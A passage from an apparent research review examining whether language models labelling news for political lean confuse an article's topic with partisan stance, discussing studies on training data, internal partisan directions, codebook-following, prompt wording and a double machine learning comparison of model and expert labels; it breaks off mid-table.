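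A measure of ideology built in the same way did badly on news. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to predict legislators' ideology, as estimated from their votes, from the two-word phrases in their speeches. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the vote-based scores in Congress but at only 0.225 with human ratings of television news. Dutta and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the language of Congress and that of television. Topic could also be part of the reason, though they did not test this. A senator who keeps mentioning oil companies is probably making a political point, while a newsreader who does so may just be reporting the news.

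### Measures that keep topic and treatment apart

Budak and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about topic and treatment separately. They recruited 749 online workers to read 10,502 political articles from 15 US outlets. Each worker first picked an article's topic from a list that included civil rights, gun regulation and the environment, then rated whether the article was positive, neutral or negative towards members of the Democratic Party, and did the same for the Republican Party. The researchers converted each five-level rating to a number from −1 to 1. Positive numbers meant bad for Democrats or good for Republicans, and the article's score was the average of the two ratings. An article that is somewhat negative about Democrats (0.5) and neutral about Republicans (0) scores 0.25, and a report on a racial-justice march that is neutral towards both parties scores 0.

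Asking about each party separately also showed that nearly all the outlets were slightly negative about both. Conservative outlets differed from centrist ones mainly by criticising Democrats more, and liberal outlets by criticising Republicans more. A single scale would have hidden both findings.

Topic had little effect on the scores. Civil rights articles averaged −0.01 in the *New York Times* and 0.07 on Fox News, both close to neutral. Scandals were the exception, because an accurate report on a Democrat's wrongdoing is bad for Democrats however it is written. Separate questions can't remove that effect, and it isn't clear that they should, because the article does contain unfavourable information about a party.

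This method misses issue stances. An outlet could campaign for gun control every day and still score 0 if it never mentioned a party. Budak and colleagues concluded that US outlets are much more alike than people believe, but their narrow question may account for some of that similarity. Defining lean by viewpoint would probably have produced larger differences.

Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *Balanced US Press*, measured positions on issues while holding topic constant. They used ballot propositions, on which newspapers, parties and interest groups take positions and citizens vote. Everyone responds to the same proposition, so topic can't explain a difference between two newspapers. On average, newspapers were almost exactly in line with the median voter in their state. But that average hid differences between issues, because newspapers were to the left of that voter on many social issues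 and to the right on many economic ones. The method only works where a newspaper openly takes a side, so it can't be used to score a plain news report.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured topic and treatment separately for whole television stations. They calculated the share of airtime that each station gave to each of 24 topics and averaged the differences between stations. To measure treatment, they adapted the measure from the study of Congress and estimated how easily a listener could identify the station from one or two words spoken on a given topic. They found that cable and broadcast news had diverged on both measures.

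Topic and treatment have no natural boundary, so a codebook has to set one. When the topic was immigration, CNN and MSNBC might discuss overcrowded camps for asylum seekers, while Fox News might discuss crime at the border. These could be called two subtopics or two ways of framing one topic, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues decided not to distinguish subtopics from framing. Haider and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a story about the economy that emphasises inflation and leaves out rising wages. The neutral report on border crossings counts as neutral only if the codebook treats "border crossings" as the topic rather than as a slanted choice within the topic of immigration.

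### Topic and rhetoric in television news

The November 2026 television study by Dutta and colleagues goes further than most in labelling topic and treatment separately. It covers more than 400,000 episodes from six US stations between 2013 and March 2025. GPT-4o labelled a sample of segments, each about 800 words long, and the researchers trained smaller models on those labels to label the rest.

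They used three prompts. One asked for a partisanship score from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), based on "the language, framing, or viewpoints expressed in the text". This wording is close to the viewpoint definition and doesn't mention concerns. Another asked for the segment's main topic. The third asked which of eight rhetorical features were present, such as blame for Republican politicians, support for Democratic viewpoints, inflammatory language and a focus on facts.

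The results by topic are some evidence that GPT-4o did not score by topic alone. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to neutral on every topic, including immigration, abortion and social justice. If immigration as a topic were enough to produce a strongly conservative score, their immigration coverage should have received one. Crime was among the least partisan topics on all stations, although the Media Bias Detector's team had reported that GPT-4o links crime to Republicans. Topic could still have shifted scores by a few points, especially since a segment could contain more than one story.

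Labeling topic separately also helps explain the broadcasters' neutrality. They treated each topic more neutrally than the cable stations did, and they gave about three quarters of their airtime to crime and to miscellaneous subjects such as weather and sport. A single average would have merged these two facts.

Dutta and colleagues then found that the eight rhetorical features together explained 73% of the variation in the partisanship score. A segment with none of the features had a predicted score of 50.4, almost exactly neutral. Plain reports on some topics could still get partisan scores. If plain reports on social justice scored 45 and plain reports on immigration scored 55, the errors would cancel and the prediction would still be about 50.

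The features may also reflect topic. GPT-4o labelled both the features and the score, and it could mark a segment as supporting Democratic viewpoints because of the segment's subject. One of the GPT-4o explanations that the researchers used to develop the features based the score on the transcript's emphasis on the struggles of undocumented immigrants and their fear of deportation. Both a sympathetic commentator and a neutral reporter covering deportations would mention these things. The researchers got similar results with labels from three trained assistants, but this helps only if the assistants did not also infer political lean from topic.

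The analysis did not include topic as a predictor. Every segment already has a topic label, so the researchers could add topic and check whether immigration segments still score further right than social justice segments with the same rhetoric.

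## Why would a model read a topic as a party position?

If a model scores a plain report on border crossings further right than an equally plain report on water bills, it must have linked the border to Republicans. There are five plausible explanations, none of which requires the model to prefer one party. The model may have learned the link from its training text, it may represent topics and parties together internally, or it may have an exaggerated picture of what each party believes. It may also apply its own idea of "left-leaning" instead of the codebook's definition, or the prompt may encourage a partisan reading. Several of these could be true at once, since a link learned in training might affect a score only when the prompt encourages a partisan reading.

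### Issues and parties in the training text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. If texts about racial justice mention Democrats more often than Republicans, a model that learns this pattern will predict better. Such a model uses the topic as evidence about the party, regardless of what a particular text says about the topic.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined samples from six collections used to train three families of open models. Two LLMs classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the four collections for initial training, an average of 5.4% of documents leaned left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the two collections for later training, which teach a model to follow instructions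 and match human preferences, the ratios were 6.3 to 1 and 4.5 to 1.

The researchers also compared the 20 most common topics in left-leaning documents with the 20 most common in right-leaning ones. In Dolma 3, the largest collection, 16 topics were on both lists, including climate change and a topic covering guns and the police. Only the left-leaning list included gender equality, LGBTQ and racial minorities, and affordable housing combined with renewable energy. Only the right-leaning list included Christianity, free markets and net neutrality. In two other collections, the lists were identical. This comparison may understate the differences, because a topic on both lists can still be much more common on one side.

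It may also overstate them, because the models classified documents partly by topic. Ceron and colleagues prompted the models to judge each document by its language, political positions and "issue coverage". They tested the prompt on news articles labelled by human annotators, who were also told to consider which issues an article covered. If a model labelled a neutral text about renewable energy as left-leaning, that text would count as evidence that the left writes more about renewable energy. Classifying documents by who wrote them would avoid this circularity. The study also didn't measure how often an issue and a party's name appear in the same document, which would bear more directly on the explanation.

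A study of how models behave gives better evidence that they have learned such links. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a small Llama model texts from two online forums and asked which party the author supported. One forum was Debate.org, where users state their party, and the sample from it contained 22,265 arguments by 3,511 people. The researchers measured performance with an F1 score, on which random guessing would get about 0.5. When they combined GPT-4o's most confident guesses for each person, it scored 0.750 on arguments about politics and 0.742 on arguments about religion. It scored 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health, while sport, music, fashion and films were less informative. The results held up after the researchers removed texts with possible political content.

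GPT-4o, the model behind the Media Bias Detector, can infer a party from text that isn't about politics. Lee and colleagues found that words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" made the models more confident in their guesses, as did "abortion" and "taxes". Such words are legitimate evidence for guessing a writer's party, but inferring a party from them is an error when the codebook asks whether an article supports one.

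However, people who write about religion on a debate site usually defend or attack it, so GPT-4o's success with religion could come from the writer's stance, the topic or both. The study shows that models have learned many links between culture and party, but not how much the topic alone contributes.

### A partisan direction inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in space and look for a direction that separates one kind of text from another. If topic and party shared a direction, the model might represent a report on racial justice much like a Democratic text, even if the report supported nobody.

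Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. She recorded the model's internal state at all 32 layers for each of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. For each layer, she then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the tweet author's party from the internal state at that layer.

The early layers contained little information about party, but from layer 14 on the probe separated the parties well. At layer 18, the probe's direction had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a random Republican tweet lay further towards the Republican end than a random Democratic tweet about 94.5% of the time. In cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets left out of its training, the AUC was 0.935. The two parties' averages were 1.94 standard deviations apart, so a single cut-off could classify about five tweets in six correctly.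 When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of tweets. The model's internal state contains more information about party than its answers reflect, but a probe's success can't show that the model uses this information when it labels an article.

This direction probably partly reflects topic, because the two parties tweet about different things. *Characterizing Partisan Political Narrative Frameworks about COVID-19 on Twitter* (2021) reports that Democratic politicians' tweets about the pandemic used more words about health and unequal effects, while Republicans' used more words about Donald Trump, the White House and China. In *Author Clustering and Topic Estimation for Short Texts* (2021), a statistical model sorted senators' tweets into topics, and the Democratic share varied widely by topic. Some of the differences, though, were in how the parties described the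 same subject. The most Republican of the coronavirus topics contained tweets that called the virus "chinese" and "communist". A probe trained to separate the parties can use both kinds of difference, and Tam did not control for topic.

Her analysis of the direction also suggests this. She used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many narrower features, and examined the ten features that mattered most for predicting party. Five had recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. These descriptions combine a subject with an attitude to it, so we can't tell from them whether a feature detects the subject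 or the attitude.

But the direction must involve stance as well as topic. Tam also pushed the model's internal state along it while the model completed sentences. With "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for equal coverage and a push to the right produced the phrase "nightmare for taxpayers", even though the topic was the same. With "Repealing Obamacare would", however, the model opposed repeal whichever way Tam pushed.

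The direction also affected answers to prompts that weren't explicitly political. When asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed to the left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed to the right. Its answers about which car to buy were unaffected. GPT-4o's scores in the Media Bias Detector were similarly selective, but the resemblance is suggestive at best because the models and tasks differ.

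Topic and treatment may be separable inside a model. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes political concepts that were mixed together in models' internal states. Using a more detailed set of concepts, it reports directions for two of them that were slightly negatively correlated (−0.17). A researcher could try something similar with Tam's data by training the probe on Republican and Democratic tweets about the same topics. If the new direction worked almost as well as the old one, topic would have contributed little. The researcher could also check where the plain police report and the plain water report fall on each direction.

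### Exaggerated pictures of the parties

To judge whether an article agrees with a party, a model needs some picture of what the party believes. If that picture is a caricature, mild evidence may produce a strong score.

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models for a kind of stereotyping that psychologists have found in people. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group, even if most members don't have it. For example, only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but fewer than 2% of people worldwide do, so people tend to overestimate how many Irish people have it. A model that reasoned this way could treat a theme as typically Republican because Republicans mention it much more often than Democrats do, even if most Republicans rarely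 mention it.

The researchers took ten questions from a long-running US election survey, most of them answered on a scale from 1 to 7. In the survey, Democrats and Republicans had given their own positions, and people had also said where they thought each party stood. The researchers asked six models where each party stood. The models generally placed Republicans further right and Democrats further left than the parties' supporters placed themselves.

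Jeoung and colleagues measured the exaggeration with a number, γ (gamma):

predicted Republican position = Republican average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. Suppose Republicans average 5 on some question and Democrats average 3. People's average γ of 0.44 would put Republicans at about 5.9, and GPT-4's average of 0.89 would put them at about 6.8. All six models had a higher average γ than people did, although the values varied widely between questions.

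Part of the apparent exaggeration may reflect a real difference between parties and their voters. The survey asked voters about themselves but asked the guessers and models about the party, whose politicians and platform can be more extreme than its voters. Comparing the models with the human guessers is fairer, because both answered the same question. The models are old, and Llama 3 8B didn't follow the pattern on a second questionnaire, about moral values.

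*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes a similar tendency in models' writing. Models that imitated real users in political debates overused partisan hashtags, emojis and emotional phrases. Neither this study nor the one by Jeoung and colleagues tested whether exaggeration affects how models label articles.

Stereotyping could better explain why a score is large than why it is partisan at all. GPT-4o's −5 for the *Guardian* column on the British riots would make sense if the model treated opposition to racism as far more distinctive of Democrats than it is. But a plain report takes no position to compare with a party's, so an exaggerated idea of the parties' positions is less relevant there. An exaggerated idea of which topics each party talks about would be more relevant, but Jeoung and colleagues asked about positions.

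### When the model's concept and the codebook disagree

These explanations concern what a model has learned about parties, and a codebook should limit how the model uses it. Under a rule that topic never counts, the model should code a plain report on border crossings as 0, even if it has learned which party talks about the border.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how far models follow the definitions they are given. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes a text toxic, then used software to measure how similar each explanation was to a dataset's official definition. Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, models labelled texts more accurately when their explanation was closer to the official definition (a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for differences between datasets). Whether a model had memorised the texts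 made no such difference.

Even with better instructions, the models repeated most of their initial errors, especially those made with high reported confidence. They fixed 51.8% of errors when their reported confidence was between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% when it was above 90%. In a further test, the researchers gave models examples, then the definition, then an explicit request to reconsider. After all three, the models had corrected just 18.7% of their errors.

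The models did respond to definitions, however. When the researchers substituted a narrower definition from another dataset, the models applied the label too rarely, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broader definitions, they applied it too often, by 9 to 13 points. Their reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it couldn't be used to detect that a definition was wrong for the task.

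These results suggest that a rule against counting topic would reduce topic-based scores without eliminating them, though this extrapolates from toxic posts to political news and from older models to current ones. Some of the errors that persisted may not be errors. Casanova and colleagues treated the datasets' human labels as correct, but they acknowledge that those labels may not always match the stated definitions.

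Halterman and Keith tested codebook-following more directly, with two small open models. They added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into some documents. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the note and the elephant are present. Both models did badly. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names so that each had another category's definition. The models evidently relied on the names' ordinary meanings.

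One of their examples closely resembles the political case. The codebook for party manifestos had a category for support for welfare, with the rule "This category excludes education." One of the models, Mistral 7B, still gave this category as its first choice for a text supporting more money for schools. The association between education and welfare outweighed the explicit exclusion. In the same way, a model could give a report on racial justice a Democratic score even though the codebook prohibited it.

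A simpler possibility is that the researchers asked for "left-leaning" articles without saying in the codebook whether topic counts, so the model had to decide for itself. Casanova and colleagues warn that a model's concept may follow the majority's use of a word, and many people would probably call an article about climate activism left-leaning. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that a more accurate model can't fix this gap in the codebook. It would apply its own reading more consistently, which would reduce the random error but leave the systematic error.

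### What the prompt invites

The Media Bias Detector's prompt may itself encourage partisan scores, because the model must say how an article supports one party or the other before giving a number. There is good evidence that a prompt's wording can change labels. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that giving a model a political role changed its thresholds for classifying texts. Non-centrist roles often made its judgements of topic sentiment less accurate, and the effect depended on the issue. Ceron and colleagues tried 14 prompts for political leaning on the same set of news articles. One version of Llama had F1 scores between 0.51 and 0.72 depending on the prompt, while Qwen 3.5 stayed between 0.68 and 0.73. But they chose the prompts to find the most accurate one, so these differences can't show whether leading questions matter.

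Their final prompt is still an interesting contrast with the Detector's. It offered "neutral" as one of three answers, described what neutral meant, and told the model to reply with a digit and no explanation. The pair of models they chose correctly identified 86% of the articles that humans had rated neutral, but only 59% of those rated left-leaning and 75% of those rated right-leaning. The models often labeled the left- and right-leaning articles they missed as neutral. Although the prompt told them to consider issue coverage, their more common mistake was to miss a lean.

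We would expect that result if a clear neutral option discouraged partisan readings, but the models, articles and scale also differed from the Detector's. The human annotators took issues into account too, so they may have left some plain reports on partisan topics out of the neutral group.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, used a question that left much less room for neutrality. They showed six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the politician or party named, and asked which was more logically plausible. The models could refuse, but the question didn't offer "neither" as an answer. The models made consistent partisan choices in over 91% of cases. For many pairs, "neither" would have been the sensible answer, so the format probably inflated that figure.

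Evidence from Jeoung and colleagues suggests that asking a model to write out its reasons can help rather than make things worse. When they added a request for reasons to the survey questions, their index of exaggeration fell from 115 to 33 for GPT-4 and from 69 to 19 for GPT-3.5. Qwen 2.5's index was already low, at about 11, and barely changed. But they asked for reasons for whatever answer the model gave, while the Detector's prompt asks for reasons of a particular kind. Their wording also let a model answer first and explain afterwards, in which case the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer.

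Halterman and Keith warn that a model's explanation for a label does not always reflect how the model produced it, though they still found such explanations useful for spotting errors.

The Detector's prompt can't fully explain its partisan scores, because GPT-4o used the same prompt for every article and still gave some of them a 0. A leading question could bring out a link between a topic and a party, but the model must already have learned that link.

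### Association is different from preference

A model with no political preference could still score a neutral report on racial justice as Democratic and one on border crossings as Republican, because it can associate a topic with the party that talks about it without favouring that party. People often attribute models' political errors to a preference for the left. There is evidence of such a preference, but it wouldn't by itself produce topic-based scores.

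Kumar and colleagues provide some of the most striking evidence that models prefer one party. When asked which version of a positive statement about the two American parties was more plausible, the models chose the Democratic version 600 times and the Republican version 48 times. With negative statements, they chose the Republican version 580 times and the Democratic version 43 times. Because the question was about plausibility, the models may have been choosing the sentence that better matched their training text, which would not necessarily show a preference. Kumar and colleagues call the results partisan associations.

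Ceron and colleagues asked models in many different wordings whether they agreed with policy statements, and compared the answers with the positions in the models' training documents. Across eight policy areas, the two correlated at 0.88 on average. The models mostly supported social welfare, environmental protection and minority rights, and opposed restrictions on migration. The correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers, and the study measured the models' own stances, not how they label other people's articles.

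It is unclear which way a model's political preference would move those labels. A model that regarded left-wing views as normal might rate articles as further right than they are, so that left-leaning ones came out as neutral. The models in Ceron and colleagues' study missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, which fits this idea, but the left-leaning articles may simply have been subtler.

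Suppose a model scores plain reports on racial justice at −2, on border crossings at 2 and on water bills at 0. This pattern suggests topic association without any overall tilt. If the same reports scored −1, 3 and 1, the water bill score would suggest a tilt to the right as well. In both cases, researchers who tested only the racial justice report would get a score that was too Democratic, and might wrongly conclude that the model tilted left overall. Averaging over topics can make the model look unbiased, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

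### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good test would use plain reports on racial justice, border crossings and water bills, written to be as similar as possible in everything but topic. An open model would label them many times under different conditions, and the test would measure the gap between the scores for the racial justice and border reports. That gap should be 0 if the codebook excludes topic. Each change below removes one possible reason for a larger gap.

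| Change to the labelling task | What a smaller gap would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the article supports either party, and offer "neither" | The original question invited a partisan reading |
| Ask for the score before the reason | Writing a reason first pushed the model towards a partisan score |
| Add a rule that topic alone never counts | The codebook had left the decision to the model |
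| Replace the parties' names with neutral labels and define each by its positions | The names themselves prompted the association |

Researchers should test these changes separately and together, because a neutral question might make little difference until the codebook also excluded topic as evidence of political lean. If the gap remained under an explicit rule, the model would probably be applying its own concept of political lean instead of the codebook's. It might also have misunderstood the rule, so researchers would need to check that it could apply the rule to obvious cases.

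Researchers could test the internal explanation by removing Tam's partisan direction from the model's internal state while it labels the reports, then repeating the test with a direction learned from tweets on matched topics. If removing the original direction closed the gap but removing the matched one did not, the likely cause would be the part of the original direction that reflects topic.

Testing for stereotyping requires articles that take a position. The researchers could ask the model where each party stands on several issues and compare its answers with survey results. They could then check whether the model gives more extreme scores to mild articles on the issues where it most exaggerates the parties' stances.

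The role of training text is the hardest to isolate because real issues have decades of partisan associations. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing neutral texts about an invented issue, such as a fictional type of permit. They could then train one copy of an open model on versions that often mention Democrats near the permit, and another copy on versions that mention Republicans instead. No text would state either party's view of the permit. If the two copies then scored the same neutral report about permits on opposite sides of 0, this would show that a party's name appearing near a topic is enough to cause the error.

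## How much more do topics move model labels than expert labels?

The closest comparison so far is in the revised version of Upasana Chatterjee's *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), which measures how far political labels shift when an article is more positive about one of its topics. When the topic was Donald Trump, labels from two zero-shot models shifted two to two and a half times as far as expert labels. For healthcare, they shifted only 1.1 to 1.4 times as far, a difference that could be due to chance. The study doesn't measure how far labels shift when an article covers a topic without being positive or negative about it.

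### Four sets of labels for the same articles

Chatterjee started with 9,830 articles that experts at AllSides had labelled left, center or right, and collected three more sets of labels. The first came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, used zero-shot. The second came from a copy of GPT-4o-mini that she fine-tuned on 2,000 articles with expert labels. The third came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, also used zero-shot. Her prompt named US politics as the context and asked for one of the three labels but didn't define them, so whether topic counted depended on each zero-shot model.

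Llama also produced the sentiment scores. It listed the people, organisations and main ideas in each article and rated the article's sentiment towards each from −1 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive). An older Llama model then matched these items to AllSides's topic tags, such as "Immigration" and "Healthcare". Chatterjee's software combined the ratings under each tag and kept the five strongest scores. For instance, praise for a hospital and its nurses would probably give an article a positive score for healthcare.

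Chatterjee used the same sentiment scores with all four sets of labels, so any difference between the results must come from the labels.

### Double machine learning in steps

A simple correlation between sentiment and labels could mislead. Articles about violent crime, for example, are usually negative. If right-leaning outlets published more of them, negative articles would tend to have right-leaning labels even if nobody based a label on sentiment. Double machine learning removes the part of the correlation that comes from which topics an article covers. For a single topic, it works like this:

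1. Turn the labels into numbers: 0 for left, 1 for center and 2 for right.
2. Train a statistical model to predict an article's label from its topic tags alone.
3. Train another one to predict the article's sentiment towards the topic from the same tags.
4. Subtract both predictions from the actual values and measure how closely the leftovers go together.

The last step estimates θ (theta), the effect of sentiment on the label:

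actual label − predicted label = θ × (actual sentiment − predicted sentiment) + remainder

Suppose articles with a certain combination of tags have an average label of 1.2 and an average sentiment towards Trump of −0.3. One of these articles has a label of 2 and a sentiment of 0.2, so its leftovers are 0.8 and 0.5. θ is positive if articles more positive about Trump than their tags predict also tend to have labels further right than their tags predict.

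Each article's predictions come from statistical models trained on other articles, because a model trained on the article itself could memorise its label, leaving little to explain. Chatterjee estimated the effects for the 20 most common topics together, so the effect for Trump is that of sentiment towards him when sentiment towards the other 19 topics stays the same. She reports each effect for an increase in sentiment of one standard deviation, a measure of how much sentiment varies between articles.

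### Trump is the exception

The table shows 10 of the 20 topics. A positive number means more positive coverage of the topic moves labels to the right, and an asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 0.

| Topic | Experts | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Zero-shot GPT-4o-mini | Zero-shot Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.043* | 0.045* | 0.086* | 0.106* |
| Republican Party | 0.037* | 0.028* | 0.046* | 0.050* |
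| Democratic Party | −0.046* | −0.047* | −0.054* | −0.051* |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044* | −0.048* | −0.060* | −0.063* |
| Barack Obama | −0.038* | −0.038* | −0.049* | −0.057* |
| Healthcare | −0.029* | −0.031* | −0.032* | −0.042* |
| Defense and security | −0.001 | −0.008 | 0.015 | 0.025* |
| Immigration | −0.010 | −0.009 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Public health | −0.010 | −0.009 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Violence in America | −0.007 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.005 |

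These effects are small. If 100 articles each became one standard deviation more positive about Trump, Llama's labels would move right by about 11 steps in total, which could mean 11 articles changing from center to right. The experts' labels would move by about four steps.

Chatterjee's claim that zero-shot models inflate effects "roughly two- to threefold" is true only of Trump. Five other topics have a clear effect in all four sets of labels, and for these the zero-shot effects are 1.1 to 1.5 times as large as the experts'. Trump is also the only topic for which both zero-shot models' confidence intervals lie entirely outside the experts' interval. Some inflation on the other five is still likely, because both models' effects are larger than the experts' for all five.

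Chatterjee also compared articles at the 25th and 75th percentiles of sentiment towards Trump, using only the 1,424 articles about him. Labels at the 75th percentile were further right by 0.316 for Llama, 0.255 for zero-shot GPT-4o-mini, 0.158 for the fine-tuned copy and 0.135 for the experts. The order is the same as in the table, but the experts' estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.270.

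None of the results for politicians and parties is evidence of mis-coding by topic. Favourable coverage of Trump is party support, which any of the usual definitions of political lean would count. The experts' figure isn't necessarily right, because AllSides has no rule for how far a given amount of praise should move a label. The results for Trump show that zero-shot models and experts give different weight to the same evidence, and the models may be giving it too much.

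### Healthcare, immigration and other issues

Healthcare is the only policy issue among the 20 topics with a clear effect in all four sets of labels. More positive coverage of it moves labels left. The zero-shot effects were −0.032 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.042 for Llama, compared with −0.029 for the experts. GPT-4o-mini's confidence interval lies entirely within the experts', and about two thirds of Llama's does. Models and experts seem to link healthcare to Democrats to a similar degree, so the result is at best weak evidence that models rely on the link too much.

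The results for immigration are more suggestive, though none is statistically significant and only Llama's interval comes close to excluding 0. Positive coverage moved the experts' labels slightly left, as one would expect if they noticed a stance in favour of immigration, but it moved both zero-shot models' labels slightly right. A model that treated immigration as a Republican topic might do this, because it would read praise connected with the topic as praise for the Republican side. However, the sentiment scores don't distinguish praise for migrants from praise for border agents.

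Defense and security is the only policy issue with a clear effect on a model's labels but not on the experts'. Positive coverage moved Llama's labels to the right by 0.025 and the experts' by practically nothing. (This follows the paper's results table. The paper's discussion reverses the directions.) With 20 topics and four sets of labels, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

Chatterjee also grouped tags that often appear together and repeated the analysis for nine clusters. In the elections and campaigns cluster (3,628 articles), positive coverage moved labels right by 0.034 for zero-shot GPT-4o-mini and 0.056 for Llama. The effects for the experts (0.016) and the fine-tuned model (0.009) were not significant. She suggests that the zero-shot models used a shortcut, a superficial cue that often accompanies the right answer. The tags "Elections" and "Presidential Elections"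 individually had no clear effect in any set of labels, so the cluster's effect probably comes from its other tags, which may include candidates.

One cluster covers environmental and fiscal topics, which are closer to the kind of issue that models might mis-code. Positive coverage of these topics moved zero-shot GPT-4o-mini's labels to the left by 0.019, while the experts' labels barely moved (−0.001). Llama's labels showed no clear effect. No labels showed a clear effect in the clusters for criminal justice, culture and education, or constitutional rights. In the White House and Congress cluster, only the experts' and the fine-tuned model's labels showed a clear effect, so topics don't always move zero-shot models' labels more than experts' labels.

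### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the difference

Researchers often check a model by calculating its F1 score against human labels. F1 falls when a model uses a label wrongly and when it misses articles that should have it. Against the experts' labels, the fine-tuned model scored 72 out of 100, Llama 55 and zero-shot GPT-4o-mini 50. Llama scored higher than zero-shot GPT-4o-mini even though it exaggerated the effect of sentiment towards Trump more.

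This is possible because F1 depends on how many errors a model makes, not on what the affected articles have in common. Suppose two models each mislabel 200 of 1,000 articles. One makes its errors at random, while the other moves articles that praise Trump too far right and articles that criticise him too far left. They could have the same F1, but only the second would exaggerate the effect.

Chatterjee makes the stronger claim that the size of the effects is largely unrelated to accuracy. Three sets of model labels are too few to establish this, and the most accurate model was also the closest to the experts.

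Fine-tuning removed most of the inflation. On the six topics with a clear effect in every set of labels, the fine-tuned model's effects were between 0.8 and 1.1 times the experts'. This is to be expected, since its training labels and the expert labels both came from AllSides. In preliminary tests, fine-tuning on too few articles made GPT-4o-mini worse. Its F1 fell from 52 zero-shot to 33 with 150 articles and 25 with 300. With 1,000 articles it rose to 69, and another 1,000 added almost nothing.

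### The first version found the opposite

The version of *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* that appeared at a student workshop in July 2026 came to a different conclusion about fine-tuning. It covered only 1,265 articles and focused on clusters of topics. It found no clear effects on the experts' labels or Llama's, one on zero-shot GPT-4o-mini's, and three on the fine-tuned model's. For example, positive coverage of social issues such as immigration and abortion moved the fine-tuned model's labels left by 0.023. Chatterjee concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model a shortcut that the experts didn't use.

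She also warned that the experts' labels might have shown no effects because the sample was small, and she seems to have been right. The social issues cluster contained just 22 articles. In a sample with nearly eight times as many articles overall, the experts' labels do show effects, and the fine-tuned model's effects are close to them.

The larger analysis deserves more weight, but the reversal shows that such estimates are fragile. The elections effect even changed direction, with positive coverage moving zero-shot GPT-4o-mini's labels left by 0.015 in the first version and right by 0.034 in the revised one. This may be partly because the clusters in the two versions contain different tags. A cluster combines sentiment towards politicians of both parties, so its effect could depend on which politicians it includes.

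### What the study can't detect

Double machine learning removes the effect that would be the clearest sign of mis-coding by topic. If a model labelled every article on immigration one step too far right, the topic tags would predict the shift and the subtraction would remove it, so θ would stay the same even if the model made this error thousands of times.

The predictions that the method subtracts might be more informative than what remains. A researcher could predict each set of labels from the topic tags and compare the predictions. If an immigration tag moved Llama's labels further right than the experts', the articles couldn't explain the difference, because both sets of labels cover the same ones. Chatterjee has released the tags, the experts' labels and her code, so this analysis should take little work.

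The experts' labels may also partly reflect the outlet. Chatterjee built her collection on an older AllSides collection, in which nearly all articles had the same label as their outlet. If experts rely on an outlet's reputation, their labels will depend less on what an article says about Trump. The zero-shot models would then seem to overreact, although part of the gap would come from experts paying too little attention to the text. Chatterjee mentions that experts may have prior beliefs about outlets, but she did not control for the outlet.

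No human checked the sentiment scores, and Llama produced both the scores and one set of labels. If it misread an article as favourable to Trump, it might also have labelled that article too far right, which would strengthen the link between its scores and its labels. Such errors can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's effect for Trump was also twice the experts', unless the two models misread the same articles.

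Finally, the study didn't alter any articles, so an article that praises Trump may also quote more Republicans or use more conservative language, and the topic tags don't capture these differences. The effects are causal, as Chatterjee says, only if the tags account for everything else that affects both sentiment and labels, which is unlikely.

### Does the direction of error depend on the topic?

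Several other studies compare models' labels with human labels or with those of other models. None isolates the effect of an article's topic on its political label, but some provide clues about the direction of error.

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked one model from each of four families to label news articles on five topics as left, center or right. For each topic, they compared the number of errors to the right with the number to the left, on a scale from −1 (every counted error went left) to 1 (every counted error went right). The table adds the direction expected if the models labeled articles by their topic, and asterisks mark significant results.

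| Topic | Expected | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and racism | Left | −0.52* | −0.49* | −0.61* | −0.09 |
| LGBT | Left | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21* | 0.27* |
| Abortion | Left | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Immigration | Right | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.12* | 0.23* |
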